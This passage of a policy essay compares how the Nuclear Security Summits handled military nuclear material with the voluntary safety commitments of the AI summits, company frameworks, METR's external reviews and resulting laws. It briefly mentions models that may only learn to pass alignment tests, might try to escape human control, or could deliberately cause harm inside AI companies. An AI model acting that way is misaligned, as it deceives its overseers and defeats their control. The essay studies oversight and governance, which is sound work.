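- Managing risk requires a written description of the likely attackers, accounting that can detect small losses, defences against cyberattack, and armed guards and live tracking for transport. States should also keep less material at fewer sites.
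- Continuous improvement requires realistic training that includes mock attacks, vetted and certified staff, and regular tests and updates of security plans.

Most of this is what the IAEA already recommends for civilian sites. The harder task was to reassure other countries, and for that the paper offers a menu:

| Step | What a government would do | Partner needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Declare totals | Publish periodic figures for each category of material | No |
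| Publish investigations | Release the non-sensitive findings after an incident, and what it did about them | No |
| Describe the rules | Publish information about its regulations for military material | No |
| Report to the UN | Tell the Resolution 1540 committee how it protects the material | No |
| Certify staff | Publish information about the training and certification of security staff | No |
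| Host peer reviews | Invite chosen partners to review its security, with limits on what they may see | Yes |
| Exchange good practice | Compare methods in small groups of states that trust one another | Yes |
| Hold joint exercises | Train with other states, and let countries without military material observe | Yes |
| Appoint a trusted agent | Let a respected expert from its own country or a close ally vouch for its security | Yes, if the agent is foreign |

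For the 2016 summit, NTI suggested a gift basket on military material that countries without any could also join. It also proposed a working group of the organisations that guard this material, such as the 12th Main Directorate of Russia's defence ministry and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

The study group included experienced former officials from Russia, China and Pakistan, which is some evidence that the idea was realistic. But they could not commit their governments, and the group had no members from India or Israel. The menu also shares a weakness with the summits' other pledges, because a government can pick the easiest item. A rival state may not trust an expert whom the host has chosen, so using a trusted agent may not reassure it.

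*Improving the security of all nuclear materials* (Fitzpatrick, Sokova and colleagues, 2016), a study for the Swiss government, took the idea further by suggesting that supportive governments apply the whole Implementation Initiative to their military stocks. The IAEA might also advise a government on whether its military security regulations conform to Agency guidance. Its experts could discuss how the state vets its personnel or maintains discipline without entering a secret site.

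Some of the officials whom Fitzpatrick and colleagues interviewed rejected any such role for the IAEA, insisting that it deal only with civilian material. The Agency's statute does forbid it to further any military purpose, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues argue that preventing theft does not further one, and that the real obstacle is political. The IAEA works well largely because governments treat it as a technical body, and a dispute over warheads could change that.

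### The case against the arsenals

In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016), sixteen countries without nuclear weapons, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, accepted that states with nuclear weapons are primarily responsible for guarding them. But they claimed a right to demand that those states "secure, reduce and irreversibly eliminate" their arsenals and the material for them.

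They argued from the summits' own goal of preventing nuclear terrorism. As long as weapons and weapon-grade material exist, terrorists may get hold of them. Guards can lower that risk, but only eliminating the weapons would remove it completely. Governments that plan to keep and modernise their arsenals for decades therefore prolong the danger of nuclear terrorism. The sixteen concluded that nobody can strengthen nuclear security by dealing only with the "relatively small quantity" of material in peaceful use.

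Brazil's *National Statement* (2016) added that military facilities, where most of the material is, have no international oversight, information-sharing or confidence-building. On this view, the narrow agenda protected the arsenals, because the leaders of nuclear-armed states could campaign against nuclear terrorism and ask other countries to give up a few kilograms of uranium without answering questions about the tonnes they kept.

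Bruce Blair, a co-founder of Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, told The Intercept that the summit "virtually ignores" material outside civilian hands and the catastrophe it could cause. He considered it a real threat that terrorists might capture and detonate material under military control.

Martin Malin, the Harvard specialist who wrote with Roth about binding standards, responded to the sixteen countries a few days after the summit, in the Belfer Center's *The gift of reminding everyone that disarmament still matters*. He agreed that the gap was real and understood their resentment. But nine of them, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, had not joined the Implementation Initiative, and six had not ratified the Amendment to the Convention. South Africa also kept hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at Pelindaba, a site that armed men had attacked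 in 2007. Malin thought the statement would have been more persuasive if its signatories had been doing all they could at home.

This gives more reason to doubt the sixteen governments' sincerity than their argument, because a country that neglects its own reactor can still be right about other countries' warheads.

Malin's colleague Matthew Bunn disagrees with them about whether security or disarmament must come first. He argues that it must be security, because no state will give up its weapons while it fears that an enemy could become a nuclear power overnight by stealing a weapon or the material for one.

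Disarmament can also create new opportunities for theft. A warhead in a guarded bunker is a difficult target, but once technicians take it apart, its uranium or plutonium has to be moved to storage, then to a conversion plant, and perhaps to a civilian reactor. Fitzpatrick and colleagues write that the risk is usually highest when material is between stages or in transit. They cite a 1994 recommendation by the US National Academies that the plutonium be protected nearly as well as an intact weapon throughout this process. The sixteen countries therefore had their own reason to want standards for military material, since the reductions they demanded would be dangerous without them.

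### Are military stocks better guarded?

Much of the dispute depends on how well armed forces guard their nuclear material. If they guard it well, the summits lost little by leaving it out.

The best-known counterexample is the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the main American store of weapon-grade uranium. It holds an estimated 400 tonnes. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through four fences, got past faulty cameras and reached the outside of the storage building. They spray-painted the walls and hammered at the concrete while guards ignored the alarms. Accounts of how long they had before their arrest range from half an hour to about two hours. The Department of Energy's inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to the alarms, and also found that the site had failed to maintain critical security equipment.

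The activists did not get into the building, and stealing uranium from it would have been far harder than painting its walls. But an armed team could have used the same delay to try to break through the doors. The site was also vulnerable to theft by employees, which fences could not prevent. According to Fitzpatrick and colleagues, staff did not know exactly what was in many of the containers and had never opened some of them, so an employee could have removed material without anyone noticing.

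Y-12 is a military site only in a loose sense, because private contractors ran and guarded it for the Department of Energy, as they do at much of the American weapons complex. People who say that soldiers protect military material are mostly thinking of warheads in service, which contained only about 13 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material when NTI made its estimates.

The military has made serious mistakes too. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber without realising that they carried nuclear warheads. The aircraft stood overnight without the required guard, then flew 1,500 miles to Barksdale in Louisiana, where it stood unguarded again until a maintenance crew noticed the warheads. They had been without the mandatory protection for 36 hours, and nobody at Minot had reported them missing, as NTI points out. This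 was not a near-theft, because the warheads never left the Air Force's hands, but the people responsible for them had lost track of them.

In 2010, peace activists walked into the Kleine Brogel airbase in Belgium and reached the shelters that are thought to hold American nuclear bombs. Later that year, others got in and posted a video. *Addressing Military Nuclear Materials Beyond the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* (Ratz and Roth, 2016) cites a 2013 report in a local French newspaper that access controls at the nuclear submarine base on Île Longue were so weak that a twelve-year-old could copy them.

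Unlike these people, thieves in Russia did take nuclear material. In 1993, two fresh fuel rods containing 1.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 36 per cent were stolen from a naval base near Murmansk. In another case, thieves broke into a store at the Sevmorput shipyard and took 4.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 20 per cent. The shipyard discovered the loss only because they had left the back door open. Most of the thieves in these cases were naval officers or contractors who worked with the Northern Fleet.

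The two thefts together involved only about 1.5 kilograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb. In 1998, Russia's security service stopped a larger plot to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the Chelyabinsk region. Nobody has said publicly which site was the target, but all the likely ones handled military material.

In Pakistan the main worry is insiders. Anne Patterson, then the US ambassador, wrote in a leaked cable that Washington was less afraid of a militant stealing a whole weapon than of an employee who "could gradually smuggle enough material out to eventually make a weapon". Militants have also repeatedly attacked bases that may be connected with the nuclear programme. In August 2012 eight men in Pakistani uniforms, armed with rocket-propelled grenades and explosive vests, attacked the Minhas airbase. They did not get inside, and nuclear weapons do not seem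 to have been the reason for any of the attacks. In 2014 naval officers working with al-Qaeda tried to seize a Pakistani frigate, which is closer to what Washington feared.

These cases show that Pakistan has insiders willing to help terrorists, but not that anyone has stolen material. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no documented theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium from a nuclear site in South Asia, and American officials have praised Pakistan's precautions.

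Civilian sites have a poor record as well. At Pelindaba, two groups attacked at the same time. One got past an electric fence, disabled alarms, reached the emergency control room and shot an employee, but fled without getting to the uranium. In Belgium, somebody sabotaged a turbine at the Doel nuclear power station in 2014 by draining it. A former worker who had had access to key areas was also found to have gone to fight in Syria in 2012. Neither case involved a theft of weapons-usable material.

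Military stocks do not look safer than civilian ones on this evidence, but we cannot conclude from it that they are less safe. Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose their cases to show that military sites are vulnerable, and they say the list is not exhaustive. A fair comparison would need the number of thefts per site or per year, and nobody outside the governments concerned has those figures for military sites.

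Even the origin of seized material is often unclear. Police and customs officers found small samples of highly enriched uranium in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011. The packaging suggests a common source, and recent reports point to Mayak, a Russian complex that handles both military and civilian material. The uranium had been through a reactor, which may have belonged to a ship or a research institute. The samples were probably meant for buyers of a larger quantity, whose size and current location are unknown.

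The risk of theft seems to depend more on the material's form than on whether it is classed as civilian or military. No source reports the theft of a complete warhead. Thieves took fuel rods, and smugglers had uranium that had passed through a processing plant, where a small loss is hard to spot. Malin makes the same point about military stocks, much of which is in plants that handle material in bulk. This weakens the case for leaving military material out of the summits, because much of it is in forms that thieves have stolen.

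Secrecy also distorts the record because governments tend to conceal incidents at military sites, especially outside the United States and Britain, according to Fitzpatrick and colleagues. A country with few known incidents may therefore be hiding more of them. Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who ran Pakistan's nuclear command organisation, asked outsiders to accept his "solemn word" that its weapons were secure. He may have been right, but a government with a serious security problem would have given the same assurance.

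### Can outsiders check without learning secrets?

A government has good reasons not to show foreigners its warheads or explain exactly how it guards them. Defenders of the narrow agenda could therefore argue that international work on military material would achieve nothing, because states would either reveal too much or offer empty assurances. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked out a way around a similar problem.

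The United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of warheads and wanted to prove, through a project with the IAEA called the Trilateral Initiative, that the plutonium would not go back into weapons. But much of it was still in the form of weapon components, whose shape, exact mass and composition were secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire the bomb, and IAEA inspectors come from many countries. The inspectors therefore had to check the plutonium without learning anything about weapon design.

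The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) explains the method. The experts first looked for an instrument too crude to pick up any secret, and found none that would work. They then decided to use very precise instruments and hide the readings. A sealed container would have to show three agreed attributes:

- It contains plutonium.
- The plutonium is weapon-grade, which they defined as no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239.
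- Its mass is above a minimum agreed for that storage site.

An inspector would have started by checking the container's tag and seal and watching the container go into a shielded chamber. Two detectors would then have taken measurements at the same time. One would have recorded gamma rays, a form of radiation whose energies vary by isotope. The pattern of energies shows whether plutonium is present and gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.

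The other detector counts neutrons. Some plutonium atoms split without any outside trigger, and in weapon-grade plutonium about 98 per cent of these spontaneous fissions occur in plutonium-240. The neutron count therefore gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the ratio from the gamma rays is enough to work out the rest:

total plutonium ≈ mass of plutonium-240 × (1 + 1 ÷ ratio)

Suppose the neutron detector measures 180 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays give a ratio of 0.06. The container then holds 180 ÷ 0.06 = 3,000 grams of plutonium-239, and about 3.18 kilograms of plutonium in all. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, the container passes on all three counts.

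A computer inside a locked enclosure, called the "information barrier", makes the calculation and compares the results with the agreed limits. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each attribute. The inspector therefore learns that the container holds at least 2 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, but not that the exact amount is 3.18 kilograms or that the ratio is 0.06.

This test alone would be a poor defence against theft, because a container would still pass if somebody took out a kilogram. Seals cover that weakness, since anyone who opens the container has to break one. An American laboratory also developed sensors that could report by radio on thousands of containers at once, so inspectors would know if anybody disturbed them.

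The experts even planned how to follow the plutonium through the plant that would melt it down to remove its secret shape. Inspectors would check the sealed containers on the way in, monitor the perimeter to make sure nothing else went in or out, and measure the finished material openly. To hide the weapons plutonium's original composition, the operators would mix in civilian plutonium, up to 12 per cent of the amount of weapons plutonium. The inspectors would not test this civilian plutonium.

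Inspectors still needed to be sure that the machine did not simply show a green light for every container, and the host still needed to be sure that it leaked no secret information. In their final report the experts recommended more work on both problems. All the technical work on secret components also concerned plutonium, although most military material is uranium. But the experts found no technical problem that would have prevented the IAEA from starting inspections. A model agreement was essentially ready by November 2001, and the parties had chosen the first sites, a store at Mayak in Russia and another at Savannah River in the United States.

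Inspections never began, mostly for political reasons. The presidents who had supported the project left office. George W. Bush's administration rejected a list of disarmament steps that included the project, and Russia's representative at the IAEA sought permission in Moscow to negotiate an agreement but failed to get it.

The two sides also offered different things. The United States was ready to submit actual weapon components, while Russia planned to melt its components into two-kilogram balls first and keep their composition secret. American officials thought they would be giving more than they received, and the two governments could not find a way to proceed at the same pace. Russia also wanted about $2 billion from other countries to dispose of its plutonium under a separate agreement, and donors never pledged the full amount. In September 2002 the three parties declared the project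 a success and closed it. They planned to meet a year later to review further cooperation, but never did.

The Initiative offers only limited evidence about nuclear security, because it was a form of safeguards, designed to show that a government was not putting plutonium back into weapons. A green light on its measuring equipment did not show that the plutonium was well guarded. Nobody has devised a similar machine for testing security, and it is hard to imagine one, since there is no single thing to measure. Security would have to be checked by peer review or a trusted agent, and both rely on human judgement. The Initiative does show that two rival governments and an international agency could agree on exactly which facts to share and which to hide. Rockwood and Shea argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that its model agreement could still be the basis for new ones.

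Other arrangements did go into operation. Russia sold the United States uranium from dismantled warheads, diluted for use in power stations, and American experts visited secret Russian plants to confirm where it came from. They took more than 40,000 measurements over twenty years without disclosing sensitive information, according to NTI. The IAEA has remotely monitored the weapon-grade uranium stored in South Africa. Between 2008 and 2013, American, British and Russian officials met one another's experts at American and Russian sites, including Y-12, to compare security practices.

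Russia had a strong reason to let the Americans in, because it was being paid for the uranium. South Africa had already given up its weapons. The exchanges between the three countries depended on goodwill and ended when relations with Russia deteriorated. So the difficulty is more that governments seldom have enough reason to allow outside checks than that such checks must reveal secrets.

### What governments disclosed in 2016

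For the last summit, the United States took several of the steps the study group had proposed. A week beforehand, according to the White House's *United States National Progress Report* (2016), it sent the Resolution 1540 process an update on the security of its military material. On the eve of the summit it published a description of how it protects that material, from guards and accounting to staff vetting. Ratz and Roth single out the description's assurance that American standards for military material "meet or exceed" the IAEA's recommendations for civilian material, which is the rule the study group had proposed.

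The United States also declassified the size of its stock of highly enriched uranium. The White House's *Transparency in the U.S. Highly Enriched Uranium Inventory* (2016) reports that the stock fell from 740.7 tonnes in 1996 to 585.6 tonnes in 2013, or by about 21 per cent. It wrongly describes the release as the first of its kind in fifteen years. Aftergood (2016), in *U.S. Declassifies Highly Enriched Uranium Inventory*, pointed out that the Department of Energy had published such figures in 2006. Obama correctly told the other leaders that the release was the first public inventory in a decade.

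A disclosed national total shows how much uranium a country has but not how well the country guards it, and the assurance about standards came from the government responsible for meeting them. Y-12 had detailed security rules in 2012, but its staff did not follow them.

Britain said it applied "strict accountancy and control measures" to its military material, and gave assurances about cybersecurity, staff reliability and regular reviews. Pakistan said it had secured "all" its nuclear material but offered nothing to support this. The other attending countries with military material did not raise the matter, and Russia did not attend. No group of states made a joint commitment on military material, such as the gift basket NTI had suggested. Miles Pomper, who had worked on the Swiss-funded study, called the neglect of military and radiological material "a serious omission" in *After NSS glamour,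 sustainability questions linger* (Pomper 2016).

The American and British statements were also a small test of the fear that discussing military stocks would obstruct work on civilian ones. Both countries described how they protected their military material, and the summit still produced a communiqué and 21 joint statements. But they volunteered this information and did not demand it from others, so the summit did not show how China, India, Pakistan or Israel would have reacted to a demand.

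## Voluntary commitments at the AI summits

Seven years after the last Nuclear Security Summit, Britain invited governments and technology companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Like the nuclear summits, the AI summits produced voluntary commitments and no treaty. But a government that promises to guard its plutonium better can order the improvements itself, because it owns the material or licenses whoever does. The most advanced AI models belong to private companies, so a government that wants them to be safer has to persuade the companies or pass a law.

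### What each summit asked, and of whom

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed on a description of the problem. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The governments "resolve" to cooperate on understanding the risks and "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. These promises would be hard to break. The nuclear communiqués made each state responsible for its own material, whereas the declaration places "a particularly strong responsibility" on the companies that build the models.

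On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and a group of leading developers as participants, but not China. Four major developers agreed during the summit to let outsiders test their systems before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Politico reported in late April 2024, almost six months later, that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

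The most specific promises of the whole series came from companies in Seoul. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the number of signatories later rose to twenty. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to:

- publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit;
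- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close its models come to them;
- explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

On paper this is more demanding than the Implementation Initiative, which had no deadline and included no commitment to close facilities that a state could not guard. But each company chooses its own thresholds, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

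Suppose a company promises not to release a model that would give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Its tests show that the model can answer most of the relevant questions. The company adds a filter to block them and concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold. It may be right, but another company could define "substantial" differently or trust the filter less, and so reach a different conclusion. Both would be keeping their promise. The text states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should make that assessment.

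It also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

The governments in Seoul promised much less. The leaders of ten countries and the EU affirm their dedication to cooperation and dialogue in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that China did not sign. The Chinese company Zhipu, however, had signed the companies' text.

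The companies' frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but the governments there had turned to other subjects. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh writes that Paris broadened the agenda to include the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. According to Business Standard, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). China signed this time, but the United States and Britain refused, even though the statement has no legal force. Britain had started the summit series, and more than half of the companies that signed in Seoul are American.

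Both countries again endorsed the summit declaration in New Delhi. The final version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The countries include the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Fortune (2026) had reported 88 endorsers when the text first appeared.

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety". The governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI and a set of principles for retraining workers. Brookings (2026) suggests that the American endorsement may mean Washington will support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI.

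Companies made separate promises in New Delhi. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, leading developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam agreed to work on evaluations in more languages and contexts and to improve understanding of how people use AI, which would inform policy on jobs and other matters. Neither promise limits what a company may build or release.

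| Summit | Who backed the main government text | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Access for testing before release (four developers) |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Published frameworks, risk thresholds, and no release if risks stay above them |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union; not the US or Britain | The Seoul frameworks fell due |
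| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Work on usage data and multilingual evaluations |

The text with the weakest commitments on dangerous models had the widest support. Downs and colleagues' theory of shallow commitments would predict this, but the agenda had also changed. Many countries in New Delhi were more interested in access to AI than in restraining the handful of companies that lead the field.

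### Which promises companies kept

The most detailed check on company promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The preamble to the Seoul commitments repeats all eight in slightly different words, so the results are also relevant to the summits.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. They then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments,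 such as the promise to commit "generally" to "protecting children".

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored higher than all ten other companies.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight was about publishing information, so a company could do everything it had promised on security and still score nothing for it. NTI's nuclear security index has a similar limitation.

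The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. This is the commitment closest to the nuclear summits' concern, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The individual scores support the lower figure. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and Amazon and Google met one each. That makes 8 indicators met out of 48, or 17 per cent.

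Anthropic was the only company whose documents mentioned a programme against insider threats. Companies can reasonably withhold some details, since a full description of their defences would help a thief. But at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but companies without models that generate them received full marks automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 per cent.

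All sixteen companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know its strengths. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this reporting is weak evidence that the promise changed what companies did, because they would have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they acted differently because of it. The Nuclear Security Summits never asked governments to show whether their pledges had changed what they did.

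The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it depends on whether a framework exists. A few days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. More frameworks appeared during 2025.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts these two as failures, so it gives eight missing frameworks instead of six. None of the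 three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sees the Seoul commitments reflected in a separate set of Chinese AI safety commitments.

Sixty per cent is well below the share of national commitments that governments reported keeping after the nuclear summits. The comparison favours the governments, though, because they wrote their own commitments, while the AI companies all signed the same text.

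A published framework may also contain little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they allow may be natural in such a young field. But they also find many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

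Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. As of November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since that February, numbered 3.0 to 3.4. The Seoul text permits such revisions if the company publicly explains why it made them, and it would be more worrying if a company never revised its policy while its models changed so quickly. But anyone checking the company's conduct must first work out which version applied at the time.

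### Outside review by invitation

Outside reviews of AI companies, like the IAEA's IPPAS missions, require the consent of whoever is under review, but the public learns more from the company reviews.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best example. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

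METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI.

AI that helps build its successors matters for the Seoul commitments because it could shorten the time a company has to notice that a model is dangerous.

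Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

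The agreement did protect METR's right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

| | IPPAS mission | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The host government | The company |
| Reviewers | Normally five to nine experts | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
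| Time on site | About two weeks | Eleven weeks |
| Main reference points | Treaties, IAEA guidance and good practice | Internal data, interviews and the company's own policy |
| What the public sees | Usually only that the mission took place | The conclusions, with much of the evidence removed |
| Power to require changes | None | None |

METR has also used its freedom to criticise. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

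METR then assessed Anthropic's next report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an "early warning threshold". Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's review may not have been the cause. Still, the public could compare two opinions on whether a company had reached its own limit, which it cannot do when the host of an IPPAS mission keeps the report secret.

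Few companies have accepted this kind of scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence for a report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. The companies could approve which of that evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. All four had already published safety frameworks, so the exercise did not cover the Seoul signatories that had not. IPPAS had the same problem with Russia, which had not invited a mission by 2016.

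Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that such reviewers should have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The conditions are sensible, but the company under review wrote them and chose the reviewers.

An IPPAS team also has the advantage of decades of written guidance on what good security looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models score on tests of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra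 wants companies to publish much more of their evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be. On this view, removing evidence from a review weakens that review and delays the standards that later reviews would need.

The government institutes that grew out of the Bletchley summit also test models with the developers' agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave the American institute direct access to their models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. Neither institute could stop a release, but two governments examined the same models and compared their results, which has no close equivalent in nuclear security.

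The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, relies on self-reporting. In 2023 it adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes their answers. The common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare than the nuclear summit states, which reported in their own formats, but companies may still leave out what reflects badly on them.

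### Do pledges prepare the way for law?

In Seoul, even supporters of the new commitments did not think they were enough. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

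The AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, published soon after the summit, put more weight on what was missing. Wang and colleagues see the lack of any monitoring mechanism as the central flaw in the 2023 White House commitments.

Competition makes the problem worse. A company that holds back a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that does not, so the promise not to release a dangerous model is the one it has most reason to break. AI safety resembles Downs and colleagues' tariff example more than nuclear security does, because an AI company that cuts a month of safety testing may gain a month's lead over its rivals.

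Companies sometimes accept delays that no law requires. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026 in which models behaved in ways their developers had not intended. She does not attribute the slowdowns to the Seoul commitments, and the incidents gave both companies a strong motive. Their decisions suggest that competition does not rule out all voluntary restraint, but they do not show what would happen if one company paused and its closest rival continued.

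The other view is that pledges prepare the way for law. It has better support for AI than it had for nuclear security, where the summits' pledges led to no new treaty. The Seoul frameworks appeared in legislation within two years. Stelling and colleagues write that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies accountable and build them into reporting requirements. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) was comparing the companies' policies with guidance from the European Union and California.

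European regulation of AI took shape partly before the Seoul commitments and partly after them. EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, after three years of negotiation, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused it. But the Act described the duties of companies with the most advanced models only in general terms. A code of practice published in July 2025 filled in the detail, with much the same provisions as the Seoul text: a safety framework, defined levels of unacceptable risk and a process for staying below them.

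Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. The code also asks for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. This combination of a binding duty, detailed guidance and outside assessment resembles what Brill and Bernhard wanted for nuclear security.

California turned the pledge into law more directly. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks either requirement can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York followed with a similar law in December.

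But the state enforces only what the company has written, within broad headings set by the law, and does not decide what risks are acceptable. A company with a vague framework therefore faces less legal risk than one that made precise promises, and the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found could become an advantage. The law also lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish.

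An earlier Californian bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required yearly audits by outside firms. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the law that passed a year later does not require them. The legislature thus required what the leading companies had already agreed to do, but not the outside audits, which most of them had never promised. This supports both the view that pledges can make a law easier to pass and the view that they can limit what it requires. Herbach feared that the Implementation Initiative could have a similar limiting effect.

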